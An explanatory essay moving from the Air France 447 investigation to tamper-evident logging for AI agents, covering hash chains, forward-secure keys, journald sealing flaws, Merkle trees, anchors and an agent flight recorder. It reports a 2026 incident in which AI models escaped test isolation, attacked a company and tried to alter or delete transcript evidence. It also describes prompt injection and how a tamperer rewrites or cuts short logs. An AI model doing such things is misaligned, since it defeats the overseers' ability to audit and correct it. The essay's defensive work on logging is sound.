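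### Evidence from outside the recorders

Investigators usually compare a recorded flight path with radar, but there was no radar coverage where Flight 447 crashed. The crew had also failed to establish a data connection with air traffic control in Dakar. The control system there showed the controller a virtual flight that followed the filed route, with no confirmation from the aircraft. At 02:47, more than half an hour after the crash, he told a colleague in Cape Verde that the aircraft would leave the Dakar area at 03:45.

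For nearly two years before the recorders were recovered, investigators studied fault messages that the aircraft had transmitted automatically for maintenance. The recordings confirmed most of their analysis but showed that the BEA had misinterpreted one message. The BEA had taken it as evidence that the crew had selected a certain display mode. The crew never selected that mode, and the message did not depend on their selection.

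The wreckage gave investigators evidence that did not rely on the aircraft's electronics. In the crew rest compartment, the floor had bent upwards and the ceiling downwards, which pointed to a high vertical speed at impact. The screw that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, had stopped at a position equivalent to 13 to 13.5 degrees nose-up, consistent with the 13 degrees on the data recorder.

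### Testing explanations

To test whether the flight controls had malfunctioned, investigators simulated the flight control computers, fed in the pilots' recorded inputs and calculated how the tail surfaces should have moved. The results agreed with the recorded movements until the end of the flight, which is strong evidence against a malfunction.

Another simulation tested how much of the climb was due to turbulence. It covered only the 54 seconds from 02:10:00, because the aerodynamic model is valid only for conditions known from flight tests. Engineers added a headwind and gusts to make the simulated flight match the recorded one, so the match by itself is weak evidence about the weather. Without the pilot's inputs, the simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The climb was therefore mainly due to the pilot's inputs.

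Investigators then asked whether the pilot had pulled the nose up accidentally while trying to level the wings. They examined his recovered seat and found that he had adjusted it to suit his build. Data from the control check before take-off showed that he had moved the stick sideways without also pulling it back. The BEA ruled out an unsuitable flying position with reasonable certainty. It left several other explanations open, including surprise, preoccupation with the roll and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

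### What the sensors reported, what happened and what the pilots understood

Investigators have to use the sensor readings in a flight recording to infer both the aircraft's actual condition and the pilots' view of it. On Flight 447, the two differed sharply.

| Time (UTC) | Instruments | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 to 02:10:36 | Left airspeed fell from about 275 to 60 knots, then recovered | Near cruising speed at first, then climbing and slowing | Both remarked on the loss of reliable speeds |
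| 02:10:51 to 02:11:45 | Stall warning sounded for 54 seconds | Stalling, at first still climbing | Neither mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up |
| From about 02:11:45 | Recorded airspeeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped | Still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The pilot flying had the impression of speed and cut the thrust |

The stall had deepened when the warning stopped at 02:11:45, but someone who looked only at the warning might conclude that the aircraft had recovered. The warning depends on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

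The last recorded values give a rough check on the aircraft's actual condition. It was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving forward over the sea at 107 knots, so its path pointed about 45 degrees downwards. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon. The angle of attack was therefore about 61 degrees, ignoring wind, compared with about 6 degrees when the long stall warning began.

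What the pilots understood is much less certain. The BEA could establish what they said and which controls they moved. It suggested that the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, because he reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes, panels that slow the aircraft. But he had earlier applied full thrust, which fits a response to a stall. The report is suitably cautious, and many of its sentences begin "it is possible that". A log of an agent's actions leaves a similar gap, since a record of every click does not establish how the model interpreted the screen.

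### Displays that neither recorder stored

To judge what the pilots understood, investigators needed to know what they had seen. Regulations required the data recorder to store flight parameters displayed on the left side, but the pilot flying was sitting on the right. The recorder did not store his airspeed display or the position of the flight director bars, which show a pilot how far to raise or lower the nose.

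Investigators reconstructed the right-hand airspeed from the data recorder, the transmitted fault messages and the memory of the flight guidance computers. They established that the right-hand probe began to freeze between 02:10:03.5 and 02:10:05, and that it was clear by 02:10:46 at the latest. It must have thawed at least temporarily in between. The evidence fitted both a longer and a shorter period of icing, and the BEA could not tell which was more likely.

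The investigators recalculated the flight director's instructions in a similar way. For some periods they obtained a narrow range of possible bar positions, and for others only an upper limit. The calculation suggested that the bars had at times shown the pilot an instruction to raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding. The investigators thought the bars had probably influenced him, but in a later passage they accepted that he may not have followed them.

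Investigators had to assume that nobody had cleared a message from the screen that lists faults. They also could not tell whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot. The BEA asked regulators to require recording of the right-hand displays and the flight director bars. It also repeated an older proposal for a camera facing the instrument panel, with strict rules to keep the images confidential. It noted that a decade of similar recommendations had produced no real progress.

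### Who investigates, and for what purpose

These recordings existed because regulations required Air France to carry the recorders, and their gaps are partly due to what those regulations did not require. International rules also determine who may investigate. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires each state to set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere (Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*). France led the inquiry because the aircraft was registered there.

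Independence here means that the investigating authority controls the inquiry and its conclusions. The BEA still needed the recorder manufacturer's software to decompress the audio, and Airbus flew tests to help identify the vibrations that come before a stall. Outsiders can check some of this work. Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal had representatives in the investigation, and ten other countries whose citizens had died sent observers. Participants also receive a draft of the final report. According to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023), the investigating authority must amend the draft in response to their comments or attach the comments to the published report.

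Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes blame and liability, which affects the questions investigators ask. The BEA's specialists in human behaviour considered whether another crew would have reacted the same way. In 13 comparable episodes of unreliable airspeed, the bureau found no sign that any crew had applied the prescribed procedure, although all of them kept control of their aircraft. It concluded that the training was inadequate, which regulators could act on more readily than a judgment about the three pilots who died.

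Courts decide blame separately and can take much longer. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Airbus said it would appeal, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

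The safety report had listed the pilots' actions among the causes, alongside training and cockpit design. The court was applying criminal law to two companies, so its different emphasis does not necessarily contradict the report. A safety report cannot replace a judgment for the victims' families, and AvioRadar's *Air France and Airbus found guilty over 2009 AF447 crash* (2026) says they see the verdict as an important recognition of responsibility.

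### Limits on releasing cockpit sound

The law requires pilots to be recorded in the cockpit. ICAO acknowledges in its guidance on Annex 13 that pilots may regard this as an invasion of privacy that other professions do not face. Restrictions on releasing the recordings partly address that objection. They also support candour, since crews and witnesses have less reason to speak freely if their words may appear in the news or a disciplinary case.

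An older version of ICAO's Annex 13 barred the investigating state from releasing voice recordings and transcripts for purposes other than accident investigation, unless its judicial authority decided that the case for disclosure outweighed the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. ICAO set up an expert group in 2014 to finalise stronger protections and later adopted new provisions. The pilots' federation IFALPA wants the protections to cover any recording made in a cockpit, on any device. Annex 13 does not define "cockpit voice recordings", so each state decides which recordings qualify.

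US law is stricter about public release. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on take-off in 1988, its crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits and about leaving the jokes on the recorder in case they crashed. According to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), the release of that audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded by prohibiting the release of cockpit recordings. The NTSB publishes written transcripts instead.

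In May 2026 members of the public got around the ban by recreating cockpit audio from images the NTSB had published. The agency was investigating the 2025 crash of UPS Flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, which killed 15 people. Investigators could not identify a high-pitched ringing in the cockpit, so they made spectrograms, images of the frequencies in a recording, and published them with the other evidence. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, pointed out that people might be able to turn the images back into sound. A businessman with no background in audio did so in about ten minutes with AI coding tools, and other people posted their own versions online. The NTSB's *Docket Status* notice described these versions as approximations of the audio. The agency temporarily closed public access to the evidence files for all its investigations, and 41 files were still under review at the end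 of May.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, defended the ban on grounds of privacy, the integrity of investigations and respect for the victims and their families. Manley, himself a pilot, accepted the reasons for withholding a crew's final moments, but he told NPR that the UPS pilots sounded calmer and more professional than they had seemed in the transcript. Because of the ban, people outside the investigation cannot compare a transcript with the sound, so they have to trust the people who made it. Investigators can still use the full recording, so the ban does little to weaken the reconstruction itself.

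### A proposal for robots

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose applying aviation's approach to robots that live and work among people. They imagine that an older woman has collapsed at home and her assistance robot is wandering around, having failed to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate.

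Their draft framework combines recording technology with an investigation process based on the questions other industries use: what happened, why it happened and what to change. Most investigations in aviation and healthcare are far smaller than the three-year Flight 447 inquiry. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many into near misses, and often finish them within days or weeks. This smaller scale would be much better suited to a household robot, or to an agent that has deleted the wrong folder.

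An investigation can begin only if someone reports the accident. Winfield and colleagues found little data even on accidents with industrial robots. They knew that a shopping-centre security robot had bruised a child's leg only because a newspaper had covered it. Their framework was still a draft when they published it, and they planned to test it in staged accidents with real robots. They also left open who would investigate real accidents.

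## How a log is made tamper-evident

Unlike a flight recorder's memory, an agent's log is often an ordinary file that the agent can edit. The company that runs the agent, or an intruder who has taken over the computer, may also be able to edit it, and any of the three might have a reason to. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation of internal security tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

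Cryptographers have developed several techniques for exposing such changes, and each catches changes that a simpler one misses. They all depend on keeping a hash, a key or a full copy of the log out of the tamperer's reach.

### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry depends on that entry and on all the entries before it. If e_i is entry number i and h_i is its hash, then

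`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here H is the hash function, and the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designers set h_0 to a fixed value, often all zeros.

The table shows an agent's log with four entries, using made-up four-character values in place of real hashes. After the session, someone changes "deleted" to "opened" in entry 3, and a checker then recomputes the chain from the start.

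| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, opened browser | 8f21 | 8f21 |
| 2 | 10:03, saved cat.png | 3b7c | 3b7c |
| 3 | 10:04, deleted notes.txt | c91e | 07ba |
| 4 | 10:06, closed browser | 5a60 | e2d5 |

The values match for the first two entries and differ from entry 3 onwards, so the checker knows that the earliest change is at entry 3. A single hash of the whole log would not show this. The checker can also test entry 4 separately by hashing its text with the stored value c91e. The result, 5a60, matches the value stored for entry 4, which suggests that the tamperer changed only entry 3. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

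*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses such a chain in a gateway, a program on a separate machine that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. Each row of the gateway's log also has a sequence number. The checking routine reports the first break and its type, which may be a missing number, a link that does not match the previous row, or a row that does not match its own hash.

The method works only if the same event always produces the same bytes. Two programs might write an event's fields in a different order, or one might write the number 1 as 1.0, and the hashes would differ completely even though the meaning is the same. Brömme therefore treats choosing one fixed format as part of the log's security. Without a fixed format, a mismatch could result from tampering or just from a software update.

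Hash chains can also make it harder to protect privacy, because removing someone's personal data from an old entry would break every later link. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by storing sensitive contents separately in encrypted form and computing its chain from their hashes. It can then erase the contents and keep the entry. The chain still passes its check, and the entry still shows whether the gateway allowed or refused a call, but nobody can recover what the call contained.

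### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

A more careful tamperer would also recompute the hashes. After editing entry 3, they would replace c91e with 07ba and 5a60 with e2d5. The whole chain would then be consistent, and a checker who had only the file would find nothing wrong. Anyone can do this because hash functions are public and need no secret, and an ordinary computer can rehash a million short entries within seconds.

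Deleting entries from the end takes even less work because nothing has to be recalculated. If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain, identical to the log of an agent that stopped at 10:03.

Both tricks fail if another person has a copy of the last hash, 5a60. The rewritten log ends in e2d5 and the shortened one in 3b7c, so neither matches. Kodathala acknowledges that checking against an outside copy is the only way to detect that someone with full access to the gateway's database has rewritten its entire log. The chain reduces the problem of protecting a long log to protecting one short value.

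### Keys that change as the log grows

Designers can also use a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. Someone who edits an entry without knowing the key cannot produce a matching code. But the logging program needs the key whenever it writes an entry, so the key has to be on the machine, where an intruder with full control can find it.

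The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in a 1997 technical report on what they called forward integrity. The logging program replaces its key regularly and destroys the old one. In the simplest version, each new key is the hash of the current key:

`k_(i+1) = H(k_i)`

A hash function works in only one direction. Anyone who has k_5 can compute k_6, but nobody can work backwards to k_4. The owner keeps a copy of the starting key, k_0, on another machine and can derive every later key from it to check the codes. An intruder who breaks in during period 5 finds k_5 and can forge entries from then on, but cannot forge entries from periods 0 to 4, because the keys that authenticated them no longer exist on the computer.

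*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) combines changing keys with a hash chain and encrypts the entries so that an intruder cannot read the earlier part of the log. The paper describes the method as requiring little computation. The method guarantees that an attacker cannot "undetectably modify or destroy" entries from before the break-in. The attacker can still delete them, but the owner will be able to tell.

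Forward integrity does not protect entries written after the break-in. If an intruder takes control at 10:04, the entry for 10:05 can be entirely false and still have a valid code. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, add that the owner does not know when the logging machine became untrustworthy, so the owner cannot tell where the reliable part of the log ends. If a computer-use agent has permission to read the logging key from the start of its session, no part of that session is protected.

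The scheme also relies on the machine actually erasing its old keys. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk, and a backup or virtual machine snapshot may preserve a key that the logging program has discarded.

Changing keys does not fully solve the problem of detecting deleted final entries either. An intruder who deletes the last entries and stops the logging program from adding more leaves a log that looks as if the computer had been switched off. Some later schemes combine the codes of all entries into one running value and discard the individual codes. The intruder can't work out what that value was before the deleted entries were added, so the shortened log does not match the current value.

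### The sealed logs in systemd

Journald's implementation of forward integrity shows how such a scheme can fail even though its cryptography is sound. Journald is the logging program of systemd, a collection of programs that start and manage services on Linux computers. Journald comes by default with almost all modern Linux distributions, according to *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues).

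Journald has an optional feature called sealing, which computes a MAC for the new part of the log at the end of each fixed period and then moves on to the next key. The administrator keeps a verification key on a different machine. After a suspected break-in, the administrator copies the log there and runs a tool that reports whether the log is consistent and up to what time the seals cover it. Ghaf is a system that turns sealing on together with its logging. Its documentation, *Forward Secure Sealing*, gives 15 minutes as the default period and states that an attacker who obtains the current key cannot forge past entries.

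Dörre and Ottenhues showed in 2023 that this did not hold for the version of journald they examined. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, the fuller account of their work, defines what a user could reasonably expect, which is that the checking tool will raise an alarm if an intruder changes, deletes or cuts off entries from any period that finished before the break-in. They found three flaws.

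The most serious flaw was that the tool did not properly check that each key had sealed only entries from its own period. An intruder with the current key could forge entries for any past date, and the tool would accept them. The other flaws affected completeness. Journald added no seal for a period when nothing happened, so an intruder could remove sealed periods from the end of the log and the gap would look like inactivity. Journald also did not fully check some of the indexes that speed up searches, so an intruder could hide entries from certain filtered views, even though they were still in the file.

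To demonstrate the problem, Dörre and Ottenhues wrote a program that altered a sealed log, ran systemd's own checking tool on it and compared what an administrator would see before and after. They also sketched a proof that a corrected scheme met their definition. The flaws arose in systemd's handling of clocks, shutdowns, idle periods and search indexes, which the underlying theory of keys and messages did not cover. They proposed a small patch for the most serious flaw that changed only the checking tool, so existing logs would remain usable.

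They contacted the developers in January 2023. In March the developers replied that none of the findings was a security vulnerability. That July, the systemd developer Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek proposed discouraging the use of sealing and later removing it (quoted in Obenour, 2023, *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*). But systemd's *JOURNAL_FILE_FORMAT.md*, as distributed with version 259, still lists sealing among the features.

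It is less clear whether the forgery flaw still exists. *CVE-2023-31439*, Debian's page on the flaw, lists systemd versions up to 262 as vulnerable but rates the problem "unimportant" and notes that the developers dispute it. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023), a separate vulnerability record, links to a proposed change to systemd's code, so the Debian page alone does not prove that the code is unchanged.

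Sealing can also fail without an attacker. In a bug report about Debian's *journald*, an administrator who used sealing on several servers complained that journald often failed to add a seal when it closed a log file, sometimes almost daily. An investigator who finds a log file with an unsealed end on such a machine can't easily tell whether a fault or an attack caused it.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

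To check one entry in a hash chain against the final hash, a verifier has to process every later entry. For a long log, this is slow and requires the keeper to hand over a lot of data. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof.

For the four-entry log, the keeper hashes each entry, giving a1, a2, a3 and a4. Hashing a1 and a2 together gives b1, and hashing a3 and a4 together gives b2. Finally, hashing b1 and b2 together gives a single value called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

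Suppose an insurer already has the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The keeper sends the text of entry 3 along with a4 and b1. The insurer hashes the text to get a3, combines it with a4 to get b2, combines b1 with b2, and compares the result with the root. The proof contains two hashes and no text from any other entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so a proof for one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a chain built from the same 32-byte hashes, half a million entries would follow the one being proved on average, so the proof would take about 16 megabytes.

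Crosby and Wallach reported that, for a log of 80 million events, a conventional hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on a single processor core while digitally signing each new root, or 10,500 if another machine produced the signatures. A computer-use agent that clicks or types once every few seconds would stay far below both rates.

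Crosby and Wallach were mainly concerned with a keeper who is dishonest from the beginning, which forward integrity does not cover. Such a keeper could publish one root today and tomorrow publish the root of a log with a different past. They arranged the tree so that the keeper can prove that a later log begins with the same entries as an earlier one.

For example, an auditor has the root of a three-entry log and later receives the root of a seven-entry log. The keeper sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes, treating the other places as empty, and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor received, the first three entries are the same in both logs. A keeper who has changed one of those entries cannot produce hashes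 that fit both roots.

These proofs reveal tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, and that a keeper who knows which entries will never be audited can change them without being detected. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and the programs that submit events must pass each new root to auditors immediately, before anyone can persuade or force those programs to cooperate with the keeper. Few personal computer owners would do this themselves, so a vendor would have to build it into the product or a separate service would have to do it for them.

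### Anchors and conflicting histories

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs that share a beginning and then diverge, which cryptographers call a fork or equivocation. An agent's operator could give its insurer a log in which the agent deleted notes.txt and give the computer's owner one in which the agent only opened it. Each log has a consistent chain and a valid Merkle tree, so neither reader can find anything wrong by checking their own copy.

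An anchor exposes the conflict. If the operator filed the hash 5a60 with an outside party at 10:06, the owner can look it up and see that it doesn't match e2d5, the hash at the end of their own version. The owner has to know where to look, because an operator who anchored the two versions under different names could send each reader to the matching one.

Brömme explains that an anchor proves a record existed in a particular form no later than the time of anchoring. It does not establish when the event happened, who wrote the record or whether it is true. If an operator first anchors a log at 18:00, an entry dated 10:04 could have been written at 17:59. A compromised logging program could also anchor a harmless substitute in place of the real message. If several agents anchor their records separately, the order of the anchors may reflect fees and network delays, so the records need their own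 sequence numbers.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Operators can store a hash in any of several places. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares four kinds of anchor by the trust each requires. The table adds write-once storage, which the paper discusses separately.

| Method | How it works | Whom a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Someone signs a hash of the log with a private key | Whoever holds the key |
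| Timestamping service | A service signs the hash together with the time | The service, its key and its clock |
| Transparency log | An operator adds the hash to a log that outsiders can audit | The log's operator, less so if auditors compare copies |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the hash in a shared ledger | The network's continued operation and the permanence of its ledger |
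| Write-once storage | A storage system refuses to change or delete the log for a set period | The storage provider and whoever controls the account |

A signed digest shows who vouched for a log, but the signer can later sign a different version. The digest works as an anchor only if the other party receives it promptly and keeps it. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, supplies signed digests of its logs. A customer's employee who edits a log cannot forge Amazon's signature, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the digests are of little use in a dispute with Amazon itself.

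Timestamping services and transparency logs bring in a third party. The best-known transparency log system, Certificate Transparency, keeps public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Both methods are inexpensive, but everyone who may later rely on the record has to accept the chosen service. Brömme adds that an append-only log gives less protection if the agent's operator runs it, because readers still have to trust the operator.

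A public blockchain removes the need to agree on one service, but a reader must still know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator has to publish this in a reliable way beforehand. The operator can also delay anchoring to give itself time to edit the log, which outsiders will notice only if someone monitors how regularly the anchors appear.

Unlike the other methods, write-once storage can keep the log itself and not just a hash. The name comes from media such as recordable discs, which a laser marks permanently, but most current products use ordinary disks and rely on software to block changes. Someone with physical access to the disks, or with enough privileges on the storage system, may be able to bypass that software. Crosby and Wallach objected that the security of such products depends on their operating correctly, whereas a cryptographic log can give outsiders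 proof.

The protection a lock gives also depends on its settings. Amazon's S3 storage service has a mode in which specially authorised users can lift the lock early and a stricter mode in which no user can. Even in the stricter mode, closing the account deletes the files, so an agent with the account owner's password might be able to destroy a log that it could not edit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They expect a timestamping service or transparency log to be cheaper and simpler when two parties have already agreed on an auditor, and they reserve blockchains for disputes between parties that have not agreed on one. By that reasoning, a timestamping service that neither side controls would probably be enough for most disputes between a computer's owner and an agent's vendor.

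### The Agent Flight Recorder

The *Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these layers in one prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call and writes a structured event, with fields such as the proposed action, its approval and its effects. It converts the event to a fixed format, adds the hash of the previous event and groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues call each group an epoch.

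The recorder then links the epochs to one another:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

Each epoch t has a Merkle root, M_t. The recorder sends a 32-byte value, R_t, to a blockchain with a reference to the previous value. If someone removes a whole epoch, the next epoch's reference has nothing to match.

Event contents stay off the blockchain. In its private mode, the recorder encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys. The recorder derives these keys from a single key for the whole epoch, so if a court orders the operator to surrender the epoch key, every event in that epoch becomes readable.

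#### What each layer detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. To test forks, they recorded a second version of the log from each of ten points and compared it with the first.

| Tampering | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchors |
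|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the final event because each event contains only its predecessor's hash, and the final event has no successor. In the earlier four-entry example, this is equivalent to leaving out the value 5a60. The 90% figure reflects that one of the ten test positions was the final event. A random edit among 10,000 events would almost never fall there, but an attacker trying to hide the agent's last action would always target that event.

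The 100% result for Merkle trees depends on the conditions of the test. The 10,000 events divided evenly into epochs of 100, so even the final event belonged to a finished epoch whose hashes the recorder had already stored. An agent that stopped partway through an epoch could leave up to 99 events without this protection, unless the recorder closed the epoch early. The stored hashes are on the same machine as the log until the recorder anchors them, so someone with full control of that machine could recompute them along with the chain, as in the four-entry example.

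Only anchoring detected forks, because a fork is visible only when someone compares two versions of the log. The test did not include a timestamping service or any other alternative to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues are therefore right that blockchain anchoring was the only tested configuration to allow neutral verification, but the experiment gives no evidence that a blockchain detects forks better than a cheaper anchor would.

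#### What the protection costs

According to the abstract, the full system adds about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes to each event. The detailed results show that these numbers are close to the totals, not the increases.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Time exceeded by 1% of events | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 bytes |
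| Structured log | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With anchors | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

The full system took 27.3 microseconds longer per event than plain logging and used 240 more bytes. The cryptography alone added about 42 microseconds, but the structured format offset some of that because its encoding was more efficient than the plain format's. Every hundredth event took much longer because the recorder had to build a Merkle tree and sign a blockchain transaction, though it could do this in the background while the agent continued.

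None of these delays would be noticeable. In Kodathala's tests of a different system, a call to a language model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, at least 23,000 times as long as writing one event with the full recorder. Delay is therefore a poor reason to omit the hash chain from an agent's log.

Anchoring costs money as well as time. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and measured the computing work that the blockchain charges for. From this they projected the fees for 100,000 events, which is almost 28 hours of continuous activity at one event per second. They assumed a price of $2,500 for Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and compared the fees on Ethereum itself with those on a layer 2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches.

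| Events per epoch | Time to fill an epoch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The second column also shows how long events remain exposed. Until the recorder anchors an epoch, someone who takes over the computer can rewrite its events without contradicting any outside record. The times assume a steady stream of events. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes to fill an epoch of 100, and an agent that finishes its task after 40 actions might never fill one. Designers could limit the exposure by also closing each epoch after a fixed time, even if it isn't full. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the exposed period grows.

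#### How far the tests apply to real agents

Most of the events in these tests came from a program that imitated an agent reading files, running commands, querying databases and delegating tasks, in proportions based on public documentation. The program's eight types of action did not include clicks, keystrokes or screenshots, so the storage figures do not cover the screen images that an investigator of a computer-use agent would often need.

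Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested the recorder on real activity by replaying five recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. The runs contained only 38 events, nearly half of them shell commands. The full recorder added about 14 microseconds to the 2.4 that plain logging took, again a small overhead. They did not repeat the tampering tests on these runs, and a script did the tampering in all the tests. Nobody has yet reported how the recorder performs against an agent trying to defeat it.

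Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured how easily an investigator could search the log. In one planted incident, a keyword search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant event. This helps an investigator, but the advantage comes from the structure of the events, not from hashes or anchors. They also chose both the incidents and the questions themselves.

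The recorder does not guarantee that every action reaches the log, and its designers say they did not attempt this. An anchor also cannot restore a deleted log, because a 32-byte hash on a blockchain proves that the log existed but contains none of its text. To find out what the agent did, an investigator needs the decryption keys and a copy that the recorder sent to another machine before the deletion.

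## What must be recorded to explain an agent's action

A hash chain can protect the entry "10:02, clicked at 512, 742" from later changes, but the entry means little without a record of the screen at that moment, because those coordinates could have held a browser icon or a "Delete" button. An investigator also needs other information that the harness has at the time of the click and that may no longer exist an hour later.

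### From one click to a useful entry

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive old files in a shared folder, and the agent deletes them. The investigator first needs the whole context, exactly as the model received it before proposing the click that deleted the files. This includes the latest screenshot and whatever the harness kept from earlier steps. A web page the agent read ten steps earlier could have contained a planted instruction to delete the files, an attack known as prompt injection. A screenshot of the folder would not show that instruction.

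Each input repeats most of the previous one, so saving every input in full wastes a lot of space. If a session has 300 steps, and each step adds a 200-kilobyte screenshot that the harness keeps in the context, full copies of the inputs contain 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 screenshots, or about 9 gigabytes. A logger that saves each screenshot once and lists the hashes in the order the model received the images needs about 60 megabytes, and the investigator can still rebuild every input.

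The entry must also identify the software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines six claims that companies commonly make about their agents, including that the agent in use is the one they documented. Checking that claim requires a record, made during the run, of the versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. A draft from the US standards agency NIST covers only the documentation of data sets and models, so a company could follow it and have no record that someone had switched off the approval step.

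The action the model proposes can differ from the one the harness executes, so the log entry should include both. Harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them to the model. If the harness shrinks a 2560 × 1600 screenshot to 1280 × 800 and the model proposes a click at (512, 742), the harness has to click at (1024, 1484) on the actual screen. An investigator who looks up the proposed coordinates on a full-size screenshot will find the wrong place.

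The screen can also change while the model generates its reply. A notification that appears in those few seconds may receive a click meant for something else. A screenshot taken just before the click would show the notification, and another taken afterwards would record the click's visible effect, which the harness's "OK" does not.

Permission is hard to record because a user can click "OK" without approving a specific action, and the difference would matter in a real dispute. Zhao illustrates this with invented records, written for teaching without running an agent. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user confirms something in the chat window. The log of that confirmation shows only that the interface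 registered it under the user's account. The server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and document, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the agent's log lists no permission and the server's log for that hour is lost, so an auditor cannot tell whether the email was permitted.

### Eight fields, and their equivalents in a robot

Each event in the Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields. Winfield and colleagues designed their recorder, the "ethical black box", for robots with motors and sensors, but several of its fields serve the same purpose.

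| Agent Flight Recorder field | Contents | Nearest equivalent in the robot draft |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | A code for the robot's decision, with an optional reason |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | None |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the question they were shown | None, though the draft can store a user's commands, such as "Halt" |
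| Execution | The exact command or call sent | The position or movement demanded of a motor |
| Effects | The return value, change of state, response or error | The motor's actual position, and sensor readings |
| Context provenance | Sources and tool outputs used, and whether the agent was in a test or live environment | Camera images, sound clips and sensor readings |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tools and add-on packages | The robot's version number |
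| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and the limits of its authority | None |

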